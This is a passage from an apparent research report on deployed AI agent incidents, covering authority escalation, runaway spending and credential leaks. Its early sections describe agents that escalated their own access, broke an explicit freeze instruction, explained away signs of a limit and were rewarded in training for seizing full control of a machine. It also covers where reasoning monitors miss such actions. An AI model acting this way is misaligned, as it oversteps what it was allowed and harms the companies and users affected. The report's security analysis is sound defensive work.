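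| Hugging Face | Most agents recognised the limit and went on | Silent authority escalation and identity separation: access to packages also gave a route to the internet. Credential compromise and identity separation: exposed user credentials still allowed changes. |
| Opus 4.7 | The agent misread its scope | Silent authority escalation and approval gates: nobody had to confirm a new target. |
| Mythos 5 | The agent explained away signs of the limit | Silent authority escalation and approval gates: publishing software needed no approval. |
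| AISI | The configuration allowed more than the testers intended | Silent authority escalation and approval gates: agents could contact strangers without approval. |
| Replit | The agent broke an explicit instruction | Silent authority escalation and approval gates: the freeze was only an instruction. |
| Salomon and colleagues | The configuration granted too much | Silent authority escalation, with both identity separation and approval gates: agents had production credentials and no prompts. |

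The causes need different remedies. The replays of Opus 4.7 suggest that stating the scope clearly helps an agent that has misread it. This does much less for an agent that has acknowledged the limit and continued anyway, and only an enforced restriction will reliably stop that agent. An agent whose configuration is too broad can follow every rule and still do damage.

Approval gates might have stopped some of these actions. OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on a set of records from the Hugging Face incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Anthropic found that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. This supports the design of auto mode, whose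 reviewer does not see the agent's explanations.

### The companies' explanations and their critics

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a post but had no tool to do it, so it gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests with the harness and instructions that customers use, attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. This result suggests that ordinary deployments are less likely to behave this way, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

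In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it had concluded that the models also showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and that its pre-release testing had not indicated problems this severe. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

Some security specialists think the models get too much of the attention. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, argues that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment and that long-established security practice still decides the outcome of such cases. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points to the exposed service credentials and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials,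 as it would against a human intruder.

This fits the evidence on how the agents got in, and a company can narrow credentials and close network routes more easily than it can change a model. But containment doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in real barriers, and in Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did. The strength a boundary needs depends partly on how likely the agent is to test it.

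Other critics suspect that the disclosures are meant as publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether Anthropic's disclosure was marketing, and notes that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting. Out-Law reports similar suspicions about the AISI cases. The Hugging Face incident is the hardest to dismiss as publicity, because the victim reported it first, without knowing who was responsible. The evidence for Anthropic's cases comes more from the company's own account, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

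### How often this happens

In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. The two counts measure different things, but the large gap suggests that the frequency depends heavily on the task, the model and the agent's level of access. A company that uses agents to process invoices can't estimate its own risk from either count.

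Case reports show that agents can exceed their authority in these ways, and they describe in detail how it happened. They can't establish how often this happens in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many deployments had no incident or how many incidents went unnoticed. Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the January intrusion. Anthropic later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

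## Runaway spending in incident records and code audits

When an agent overspends, the harm is usually a bill, which a company can pay without telling anyone. Most public evidence of runaway spending therefore comes from bug reports about agent software and from its source code. The press has also reported overspending at a few large companies, though some of them were simply paying for heavy use.

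### A catalogue of 63 overruns

In June 2026, Khan published a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns in 21 open-source projects, mostly frameworks for building agents. Each entry is based on a public GitHub report and quotes a user or maintainer. The retry loop in Khan's tests of spend caps came from this catalogue.

Khan selected agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars that either offered a setting for budgets or usage limits or had a report of runaway costs. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "budget", and kept those that stated a loss, described a specific mechanism or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. The resulting 110 entries consist of the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which a maintainer accepted that a limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for a limit and 5 borderline cases.

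The largest loss was €2,000 (about $2,150), which is much of the total recorded in the catalogue. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the product got stuck in a loop while shortening its record of the session, which harnesses do partly to save money. At least ten other reports from late 2025 describe the same fault.

Maintainers fixed some of these faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is partly because the evidence came from bug reports, which a prevented overrun is unlikely to produce.

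### Why the overruns happened

Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the confirmed overruns, by their main mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users can't see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Parallel delegation | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 | 3 |
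| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

A spend cap would end a retry loop regardless of what started it. Untracked costs are harder to control because a cap can limit only the spending it counts, as Khan showed in simulations of incomplete usage reports.

Growing context can make even a single call expensive. In the Mastra framework, a component that uses a model to observe the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in one call, which would cost $6 at $3 per million. Another user's software converted a single image into text and exceeded the model's context limit 31 times over. Shortening long results would help, but the maintainers of the smolagents framework decided against it because it could introduce errors that nobody would notice.

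Delegating tasks in parallel can cause a race condition in which several agents each treat the same money as available. In some other entries, a limit existed but did not work. Mastra had a limit on model tokens but did not check it on each pass of the loop, and in the six cases of dropped settings, the developer set an option that never took effect.

### How far to trust the counts

A second person labelled the entries without seeing the original labels. The two raters agreed in 101 of 113 comparisons on whether a report described a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's view of the problem. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 35% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance:

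*κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.84*

The labels identify 82 of the 110 entries as bugs. The 63 confirmed overruns come from a separate grouping that the agreement study did not score, so the high agreement does not directly support that figure. Khan also warns that the line between an overrun and a feature request is partly a matter of convention.

Agreement on the mechanisms was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. It was higher for invisible costs (0.78) and for problems with images and other media (0.65), but many entries fit more than one mechanism. For example, one user wanted to stop the software from retrying after a time-out, but the software was ignoring the setting that should have limited retries. That entry is both a retry loop and a dropped setting. The table is therefore useful as a list of what goes wrong, but it doesn't reliably show which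 problems are most common.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in projects that different teams built independently. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects and reports partly for signs of overruns, and nobody knows how many agent runs stayed within budget. The catalogue also leaves out closed-source products and incidents that companies recorded only internally. That may be why its largest loss is so small, since a large company is unlikely to report a six-figure bill on GitHub.

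To check whether the problem was limited to the chosen projects, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects selected without any words about cost. Twelve had reports that appeared to qualify for the catalogue. One person did all the labelling, usually from a title and first comment, so this is weaker evidence than the main catalogue. It still suggests the problem is widespread across projects, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs per user or per run.

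The dates do not establish a trend either. The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025 and 15 from the first four months of 2026, but the number of agent frameworks and users also grew over this period.

### An audit of unbounded loops

A loop can be visible in an agent's code before it costs anyone money. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched for such loops in 6,549 public repositories, one per agent project.

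Their program, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running it. It works out which steps can lead to which others, including steps that a framework triggers behind the scenes, and looks for circular paths. It keeps a path if each pass can call a model or a tool, or add to the agent's record, and if no effective limit covers it. A language model then filters out likely false alarms, and the researchers check what remains:

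| Stage | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Possible unbounded loops in the code | 340 | 264 |
| Warnings after filtering by a language model | 74 | Not reported |
| Loops confirmed by the researchers | 68 | 47 |

Most large frameworks offer limits on turns or repetitions, but developers may leave them out, switch them off or apply them to the wrong part of the program. Suppose one agent writes a report and another keeps sending it back for improvement. A ten-turn limit on the writer resets each time the report comes back, so it does not limit how many times the two agents repeat the exchange.

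Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the 68 confirmed loops, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no turn limit for 14. In an example assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and tries again, with no maximum number of attempts. In another project, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan, also without a limit, until the program can read the reply and accepts it.

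### A search that only the model can end

Hou and colleagues explain the problem with code from an open-source project called Bisheng, which lets one company's models search the web. Each pass of the loop works as follows:

1. The program sends the conversation so far to the model.
2. The reply comes back with a finish reason, a short code that indicates why the model stopped writing. It may have completed its answer, or it may want to use a tool.
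3. If the model wants a web search, the program adds the model's request and a matching tool message to the conversation.
4. If the finish reason is missing or indicates that the model wants a tool, the program starts again from the first step. Otherwise it returns the answer.

This loop ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool. The program sets no maximum number of searches and no time limit. Its break statement exits only an inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in a single reply. If the model's only request is for a tool other than web search, the program exits the inner loop without adding anything to the conversation, then sends the same conversation again.

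In most runs the model will presumably find the information and answer. But poor search results could lead it to search repeatedly, with each search costing more than the last. A counter that ended the loop after, say, ten passes would limit the spending regardless of what the model did.

### What "confirmed" means, and what the audit missed

The audit by Hou and colleagues is evidence of exposure to runaway spending but not of money lost, because they confirmed the loops by reading code rather than by running agents until they overspent. Nothing in the code forces a confirmed loop to end, but the loop may never have run for long in practice, and a company may have put a time-out or an account limit around it that does not appear in the repository. Projects needed only one GitHub star to qualify, so some may have few users.

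Of the 74 warnings, 68 were correct (91.9% precision). The six false alarms flagged real loops that had limits the program did not detect, such as a framework's default of three repetitions.

The audit missed at least seven unbounded loops, but the total is unknown. Hou and colleagues found these seven, which IAL-Scan had not reported, by rechecking the 264 projects with possible loops. They used a coding agent that examined each project and a model that read files one at a time. These methods could have missed others. The coding agent found only 50 of the 68 confirmed loops and ran out of time or failed in 75 projects, while the model found 23 and read just over a third of the Python files. The researchers did not recheck the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no possible loops.

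The language model also made the results vary. Three runs on the same 340 possible loops caught 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed ones. With other models as the filter, the program caught between 41 and 54. A team using such a scanner would benefit from running it several times, or from reading the unfiltered list if it has only a few projects to check.

The audit confirmed unbounded loops in 47 of the 6,549 projects, so at least 0.7% of them had one. The share that could overspend may be higher, because a project with a limit of 200 turns would normally pass the audit, and 200 turns can be expensive when the record keeps growing.

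### Safeguards in MCP repositories

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested attacks that inflate an agent's bill and searched public code for safeguards against them. They examined 3,830 repositories of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, and of software that carries their messages. Their first scan covered only part of the code, typically one file per repository, and found working safeguards in 71 of them (1.9%).

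They then chose 100 repositories at random and searched all the code in the 95 that were still public. Seventeen (17.9%, 95% confidence interval 11.5% to 26.8%) had a safeguard. The first scan, which was only partial, had missed 16 of these 17. Only one repository limited cost, and none combined all four limits that the researchers had tested against recorded attacks.

These figures are low, but a tool server is not the natural place for a spend cap, because it returns a result and usually can't access what the model provider charges afterwards. When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, the maintainers closed the report and replied that the host application (the harness, in most agents) should limit what goes back to the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also want the limits there. Their audit is good evidence that a company can't rely on its tools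 to contain costs, but it doesn't show whether harnesses have caps. It also couldn't detect limits that a company sets when it deploys the software.

The two audits measured different things, so their results do not conflict. Hou and colleagues looked for a specific fault in complete agent projects and found it in few of them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues looked for safeguards in the tools agents use and seldom found them. A tool without a safeguard does no harm if the harness has a good one, but then only the harness can stop a runaway agent.

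### Amazon's $1.8 million project

Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed attempt to use Claude Sonnet to match authors' details with its product listings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report of 30 July. The project ran 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for about five months. Two other projects had smaller overruns of $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system to speed up deliveries.

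The percentages imply that the author project had a budget of about $200,000. If it spent at a steady rate over the five months, it would have passed that budget in just over two weeks. Even a cap at twice the budget would have stopped the spending at about $400,000.

Neither Tom's Hardware nor The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* (2026) reports that a loop caused the overrun. The Next Web mentions retry loops only to explain how such bills can arise in general. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* attributes the overruns to mistakes in deploying AI and a lack of spending controls, after staff tried to move tasks from conventional programs to AI models. The project may not even have used an agent, since a program that sends each product listing to a model once could also run up a large bill. The case is strong evidence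 of what can happen without an enforced cap, but not of how agents behave.

The Next Web argues that Amazon's cloud business sells the tools that would have caught the problem, including discounts for batch processing and cheaper models. These would have reduced the bill but might not have stopped the project. Claude Haiku costs a third as much as Sonnet, so the same work would have cost about $600,000 with Haiku, still three times the budget. The automated spending limits that Amazon's engineers are now building address the fault more directly.

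Amazon replied that these were small, isolated examples and did not represent how its teams use AI. The reported cases can't show whether that is true, because they came from an internal meeting about overspending, where engineers would naturally discuss the worst projects rather than typical ones.

### Heavy use without a loop

Some agents do useless work because people have an incentive to run them. The Financial Times article *‘We created a monster’* describes engineers at Amazon who deployed agents to climb internal leaderboards of AI use. Amazon told employees to stop using AI for its own sake, and later dropped the leaderboard. A search for unbounded loops would not find this problem, because the agents may have stopped when their users intended.

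Uber used up its AI budget early in 2026 and then limited each person to $1,500 a month, according to AI Brief's *Companies rein in AI usage as agent costs strain budgets* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. The available reports suggest that the cause was heavy use. Even when every agent works correctly, a budget can run out if more employees use agents or give them longer tasks than the company expected. Tom's Hardware reports that Uber's chief technology officer saw no link between encouraging heavy AI use and shipping successful products.

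Other companies have made similar cuts. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* uses leaked messages and internal dashboards to show that companies including Amazon, Adobe and Citi were restricting employees' AI use or urging them to use less powerful models. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, described a wider shift towards cheaper open-source models in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*. Switching to cheaper models is a sensible way to reduce the cost of useful work, but it doesn't stop a runaway agent and only lowers the cost of each pass through its loop.

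A monthly allowance like Uber's limits both kinds of spending if the company enforces it, but it only loosely limits any single run. Without caching, the 200-turn job costs $122.40, so an agent could run it 12 times before exhausting one person's $1,500. An allowance for each person may also miss an automated project that runs under a shared service account, because its spending isn't assigned to any one person. A company would need a separate cap on each run or project to catch an overrun like Amazon's.

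## Incidents in which agents' credentials were stolen or leaked

Outsiders can also run up a company's AI bill if they get hold of its keys, and many of the same keys open its data. Companies have lost agents' credentials by four main routes:

- A thief steals them from a supplier that stores access tokens for many customers.
- A thief reaches them through a software package, or through the system that builds and publishes it.
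- They sit in files, settings or an environment that the agent can read, and somebody else finds them there.
- The agent itself reveals them while it works.

Nobody has rerun these incidents with better credentials, so one can only infer what a narrower scope or a shorter lifetime would have changed.

### Access tokens stored by a supplier

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, and Salesloft held the access tokens for these connections. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from many customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

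The intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They then moved into Drift's cloud environment and took the access tokens, according to *TIPS #37*, an investment firm's blog post (Shook, 2026). Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse and roughly five months after the intruders first got in.

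The activity was hard to notice because it came from an application that customers had already approved. Shook points out that this got it past extra login checks and ordinary monitoring. The thieves also deleted the jobs they had used to export data, but the logs survived, so customers could find out what had been copied.

Revocation ended the thieves' access to Salesforce, but they still had the data they had already taken. Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to collect more credentials. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Each customer therefore had to search its own records for credentials and replace any it found.

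The first revocation also didn't cover access tokens for Drift's email connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had taken these tokens and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked them and advised customers to treat every credential stored in Drift, or connected to it, as compromised.

Limiting Drift's access to customer records would probably have helped most. The stolen access tokens let the thieves read and bulk-export records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. If Drift had been able to look up only the customer it was talking to, bulk copying would have been much harder, and the thieves would not have obtained many of the passwords in those records.

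Shorter-lived access tokens would probably have helped less, because the thieves had also stolen the credentials that Drift used to obtain new tokens and could have replaced each one when it expired. Giving every customer a separate token also did little to contain the theft, because the thieves could take them all from one supplier.

This case is evidence about the risk of connected suppliers more than about the behaviour of agents. It did not depend on misleading Drift's AI model, and any program with the same connections would have needed similar access tokens.

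### The dispute over Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing Anthropic under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Tech Report's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

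Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of systems, including some business contact details and basic account records. It says its source code, model weights and customers' conversations with its models were never exposed. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

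The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. If so, the whole effort may have taken longer than the 12 hours.

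Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, and neither news report mentions a stolen credential. The Cathedral case may therefore not be a credential compromise, and it can't show whether different credentials would have helped. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, as The Record reports.

It does resemble the Drift thefts in one way, because outsiders reached a company's data through products it had bought and connected. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but acknowledged that connected applications are a difficult problem for every company.

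### The release credential at Cline

Cline makes a coding agent and publishes a command-line version of it through npm, a public registry for software packages. In February 2026, an outsider with Cline's publishing credential released an unauthorised version. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the exposure to a different agent, which Cline used to sort problem reports from the public:

| Date | What happened |
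|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline set up the sorting agent, which could run commands and accepted reports from anyone with a GitHub account |
| 1 January 2026 | The security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported that outsiders could misuse it |
| 9 February | Adnan Khan published the finding, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the agent and began replacing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | An outsider used the npm credential to publish the unauthorised version |
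| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the credential |

The sorting agent could read Cline's code and write on problem reports, but it had no permission to publish releases. It shared temporary storage with the automated job that did publish them, and that job could use the release credentials. Someone who misled the agent could therefore affect the release job. Checking the agent's permissions alone would not have revealed that the two jobs were not isolated from each other.

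Cline first acted 39 days after the private report, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. Its staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active credentials, but that page did not list the exposed one. The outsider used the exposed credential eight days later. Cline now tests each revoked credential to confirm that it no longer works.

The unauthorised version was identical to the real one except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Shook puts the number of affected machines at about 4,000. Cline describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project and found no theft of user data. The security company Endor Labs also judged the impact low in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. But the users had not chosen to install another agent, and the outsider could have used the same credential to publish something far more harmful.

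The case offers some evidence for giving each product separate credentials. Cline also distributes extensions for two code editors. One had its own repository and publishing credentials, which the flaw never exposed. Cline replaced the credentials for the other on 9 February. It checked every release from the period and found no unauthorised version of either extension. If one credential had covered all of Cline's products, the mistake with npm would probably have exposed them all.

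A short-lived credential would probably have prevented the release on 17 February. If it had expired at the end of each publishing job, a copy taken on or before 9 February would have been useless by then, even though Cline deleted the wrong credential. A short-lived credential would not have stopped someone who controlled the release job while it was running, because they could have published immediately.

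Cline already had a more secure way to publish, but the attacker apparently bypassed it with the long-lived credential, according to Endor Labs. Short-lived credentials give little protection while an old key still works. Cline has since removed its long-lived npm credentials and publishes only from a verified release job.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malicious updates to popular npm packages, including nx, that led to the theft of thousands of developer credentials. The malware searched each machine for secrets and checked whether the developer had installed Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q agent. Such agents already have permission to read files, which makes them useful to a thief. Keeping long-lived keys off developers' machines would leave less for either the malware or an agent to find.

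### Passwords saved with approved commands

Some credentials leak because of how a coding agent stores approvals. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves a rule in the project's settings file. The rule may be a general pattern or the exact command. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that if the exact command contains a password, the password is saved in the file too.

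The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files in November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret, according to Khandelwal (2026), in *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys*. Those 1,122 files contained 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, and others included 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. One secret was a database vendor's own administrator-level cloud key, and another was the owner's password for a database of medical records.

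Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, so its count of 1,379 may include some that did not, though one company it contacted confirmed that its key was live. A smaller search by Lakera gives firmer evidence of how many work. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 published packages and found 428 with the same kind of settings file. About one in 13 of the settings files (33 files, from 30 packages) contained live credentials. Neither search measured how often thieves found and used the secrets.

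Claude Code tries to keep the file private by telling Git, the software that tracks changes to a project, to ignore it. But this setting applies only to one user's computer and has no effect if the file is already in the project's history. Khandelwal reports that 539 of 1,105 repositories contained a change to the file that listed Claude as co-author. Apiiro concludes that Claude itself often publishes the file. This is plausible, but the co-author label doesn't show who first typed the password or who decided to make the repository public.

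Deleting the file does not revoke the credentials in it. Older versions held another 734 secrets that were no longer in any current copy, usually because somebody had deleted the file. Other users had also made 211 copies of whole projects, which contained the same secrets as the originals. Apiiro therefore recommends replacing every exposed credential before cleaning up the files. Automatic scanners may not warn in time, because they are better at recognising known kinds of key in source code than passwords inside saved commands, according to TechTalks.

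A short credential lifetime would probably make more difference here than it would have made for Drift. In half of the affected repositories, the secret had been public for at least 217 days. A 15-minute access token would have expired long before most people could find it, whereas a fixed password works until somebody changes it. If a password has to last, limiting its permissions would still reduce the damage, since a login that can only read test data is much less dangerous than a database owner's login. Where a database accepts only fixed passwords, a credential broker could keep the password out of the command.

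### Temporary credentials inside a sandbox

A flaw in a toolkit for AWS agents shows why short-lived credentials still need a narrow scope. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found the flaw in a function that installs software in an agent's sandbox. Harmful input could make the sandbox run commands. If the customer had attached an AWS role (a set of permissions for programs) to the sandbox, the commands could also collect the role's temporary credentials.

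AWS fixed the flaw in April 2026, but Garcia found a way around the fix, and a second fix followed in July. The first fix therefore left customers exposed for about three months. Because this was research, not a theft, there is no time to detection to report.

An attacker with the stolen credentials would have only the permissions of the attached role, which might cover a single folder or the whole account. If the customer had attached no role, there would be no such credentials to steal.

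If the credentials expired or the customer revoked them, an attacker who could still run commands in the sandbox could probably collect new ones, so the customer would also have to close the sandbox or correct the flaw. Narrowing the role's permissions reduces what the attacker can do, even with new credentials.

Anthropic's agent for Slack uses a credential broker outside the sandbox, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag*. That would leave no key in the sandbox to copy, but the broker would have to allow only what the agent's role allows.

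### Agents that reveal secrets themselves

An agent can also leak credentials without an intruder. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables, settings that often hold secrets, and exposed live passwords. The assistant later reported that it had leaked production passwords and credentials for a human-resources system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

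As with Replit's agent, the admission is weak evidence of why the agent did this, but what happened is easy to explain without assuming the agent intended to leak anything. An agent that can't find a setting may well read everything nearby, and the harness then adds whatever the agent reads to the record and sends it to the model.

In an experiment published on a personal blog, Roleke put realistic but fake secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, sent to their model providers. When Roleke asked the agents to look around a project and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. In one project, the agents sent only one secret on average, although several were available.

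The request was likely to lead agents to configuration files, so the result doesn't apply to every coding task. Sending a secret to a model provider is also less serious than publishing it, because the provider may have a contract to protect the data. Even so, the company no longer controls every copy. Deleting the conversation on its own computer would not affect the provider's records, so the company would have to replace the secret to be sure nobody could use those copies.

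Narrower access would probably have prevented much of the harm in the case Udinmwen describes. A code review does not normally require production passwords or access to human-resources data, so the company could have kept both out of the agent's environment. Removing secrets also worked in the small test of a cloud agent. If the review had needed a credential, a short-lived one would have limited how long anyone could use the leaked copy. Short-lived credentials would have helped less over ten sessions if the agent had received a new one each time and could reveal that one too.

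### How a stolen key becomes a bill

Anyone who steals the API key for an AI model can use the model at the owner's expense. Coding agents often hold such a key, and Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes how an attacker could use a shared project's settings against developers who open the project. Any contributor who can change a project can change its settings, so a developer can expose a key by working on somebody else's code.

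The reports on these incidents give no figure for charges that a thief ran up. Their timelines can still show how much a delay might cost. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to run 50 long agent jobs a day, each with 200 turns and no caching. At the illustrative price of $122.40 per job, this costs $6,120 a day. The company could either have no spend cap or have one that stops the key at $200 a day:

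| Time until the company revokes the key | Cost without a cap | Cost with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, as with Cline's unauthorised release | $2,040 | $200 |
| 12 days, as with the misuse of Drift's access tokens | $73,440 | $2,400 |
| 30 days, if nobody notices before the monthly bill | $183,600 | $6,000 |

The thief would reach the daily cap in about 47 minutes. This estimate uses an invented rate of use, and a thief could work faster or slower. Without a cap, the loss depends almost entirely on how quickly somebody notices the theft.

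The spending cap also has to apply to the key itself. Many companies count spending at a gateway that passes requests to the provider. If a thief steals the provider's key and calls the provider directly, the requests bypass the gateway and its cap. The company would need a spending limit on its provider account, or a broker that keeps the provider's key from the agent.

A shared cap also means that a thief can use up the day's allowance and stop all the company's agents from working. Giving each agent its own key and cap would limit the disruption to one agent. It would also make a careful thief easier to spot, because spending of only $50 a day might go unnoticed in a large company's total but would stand out on the account of an agent that had no work to do.

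A cap on model use would not protect the AWS accounts whose keys the thieves in the Drift incident were looking for, so those accounts would need their own limits.

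## Surveys of deployments and official guidance

Surveys can reach companies that have never published anything about problems with their agents. Security vendors paid for the main surveys, and headline figures that look similar often measure different things.

### Four surveys of agent incidents

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to the Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Zenity, which sells software for governing agents, commissioned another Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). It had 445 respondents, also from IT and security, according to the news site Claw Times.

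According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the vendor Cequence. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. The oldest of the four surveys is from SailPoint (2025), which sells identity software. Its 353 respondents were IT professionals, according to CFO Dive.

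| Survey | What the respondent's organisation had experienced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Agents exceeding their permissions occasionally or sometimes | 53% |
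| EMA, for Cequence | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| SailPoint | An unintended action by an agent | 80% |

The Cloud Security Alliance published its two surveys five days apart. If both samples were random, chance would almost never produce a gap as large as 65% versus 47%, so the difference probably comes from the question wording or the choice of respondents. The release for the first survey doesn't define "incident". Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* describes the incidents behind the same 65% figure as "security" incidents, a narrower term than "agent-related", which could include ordinary faults.

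In the Token Security survey, 61% reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial losses. These percentages appear to cover only respondents who had an incident, in which case about 40% of the whole sample had data exposed and 23% lost money. Nobody reported an incident without a material effect on the business, which suggests that respondents left out minor incidents or that the questions led them to name some harm.

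EMA's figure of 65% includes near misses. TechInformed reports that it combines the 29% of respondents whose organisations suffered a measurable impact with the 36% who caught a problem before it had one.

SailPoint's 80% is the share of organisations whose agents took any unintended action, though people sometimes quote it as the share whose agents acted beyond their scope. Tech Edition (2025) lists more specific answers, including unauthorised access to systems (39%) and downloads of sensitive files (32%). CFO Dive adds that 16% of respondents said an agent had inappropriately ordered something. The 39% is closer to silent authority escalation than the 80%, though some of that access may have followed an attack. The most relevant result for credential compromise is that 23% said someone had manipulated their agents into revealing credentials.

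It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to all the organisations surveyed or only to those with agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reports that 82% of the organisations in SailPoint's survey used agents. The first reading would therefore mean that nearly every organisation with agents had seen an unintended action, and the second that about 66% of all organisations surveyed had.

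### From organisations to agents

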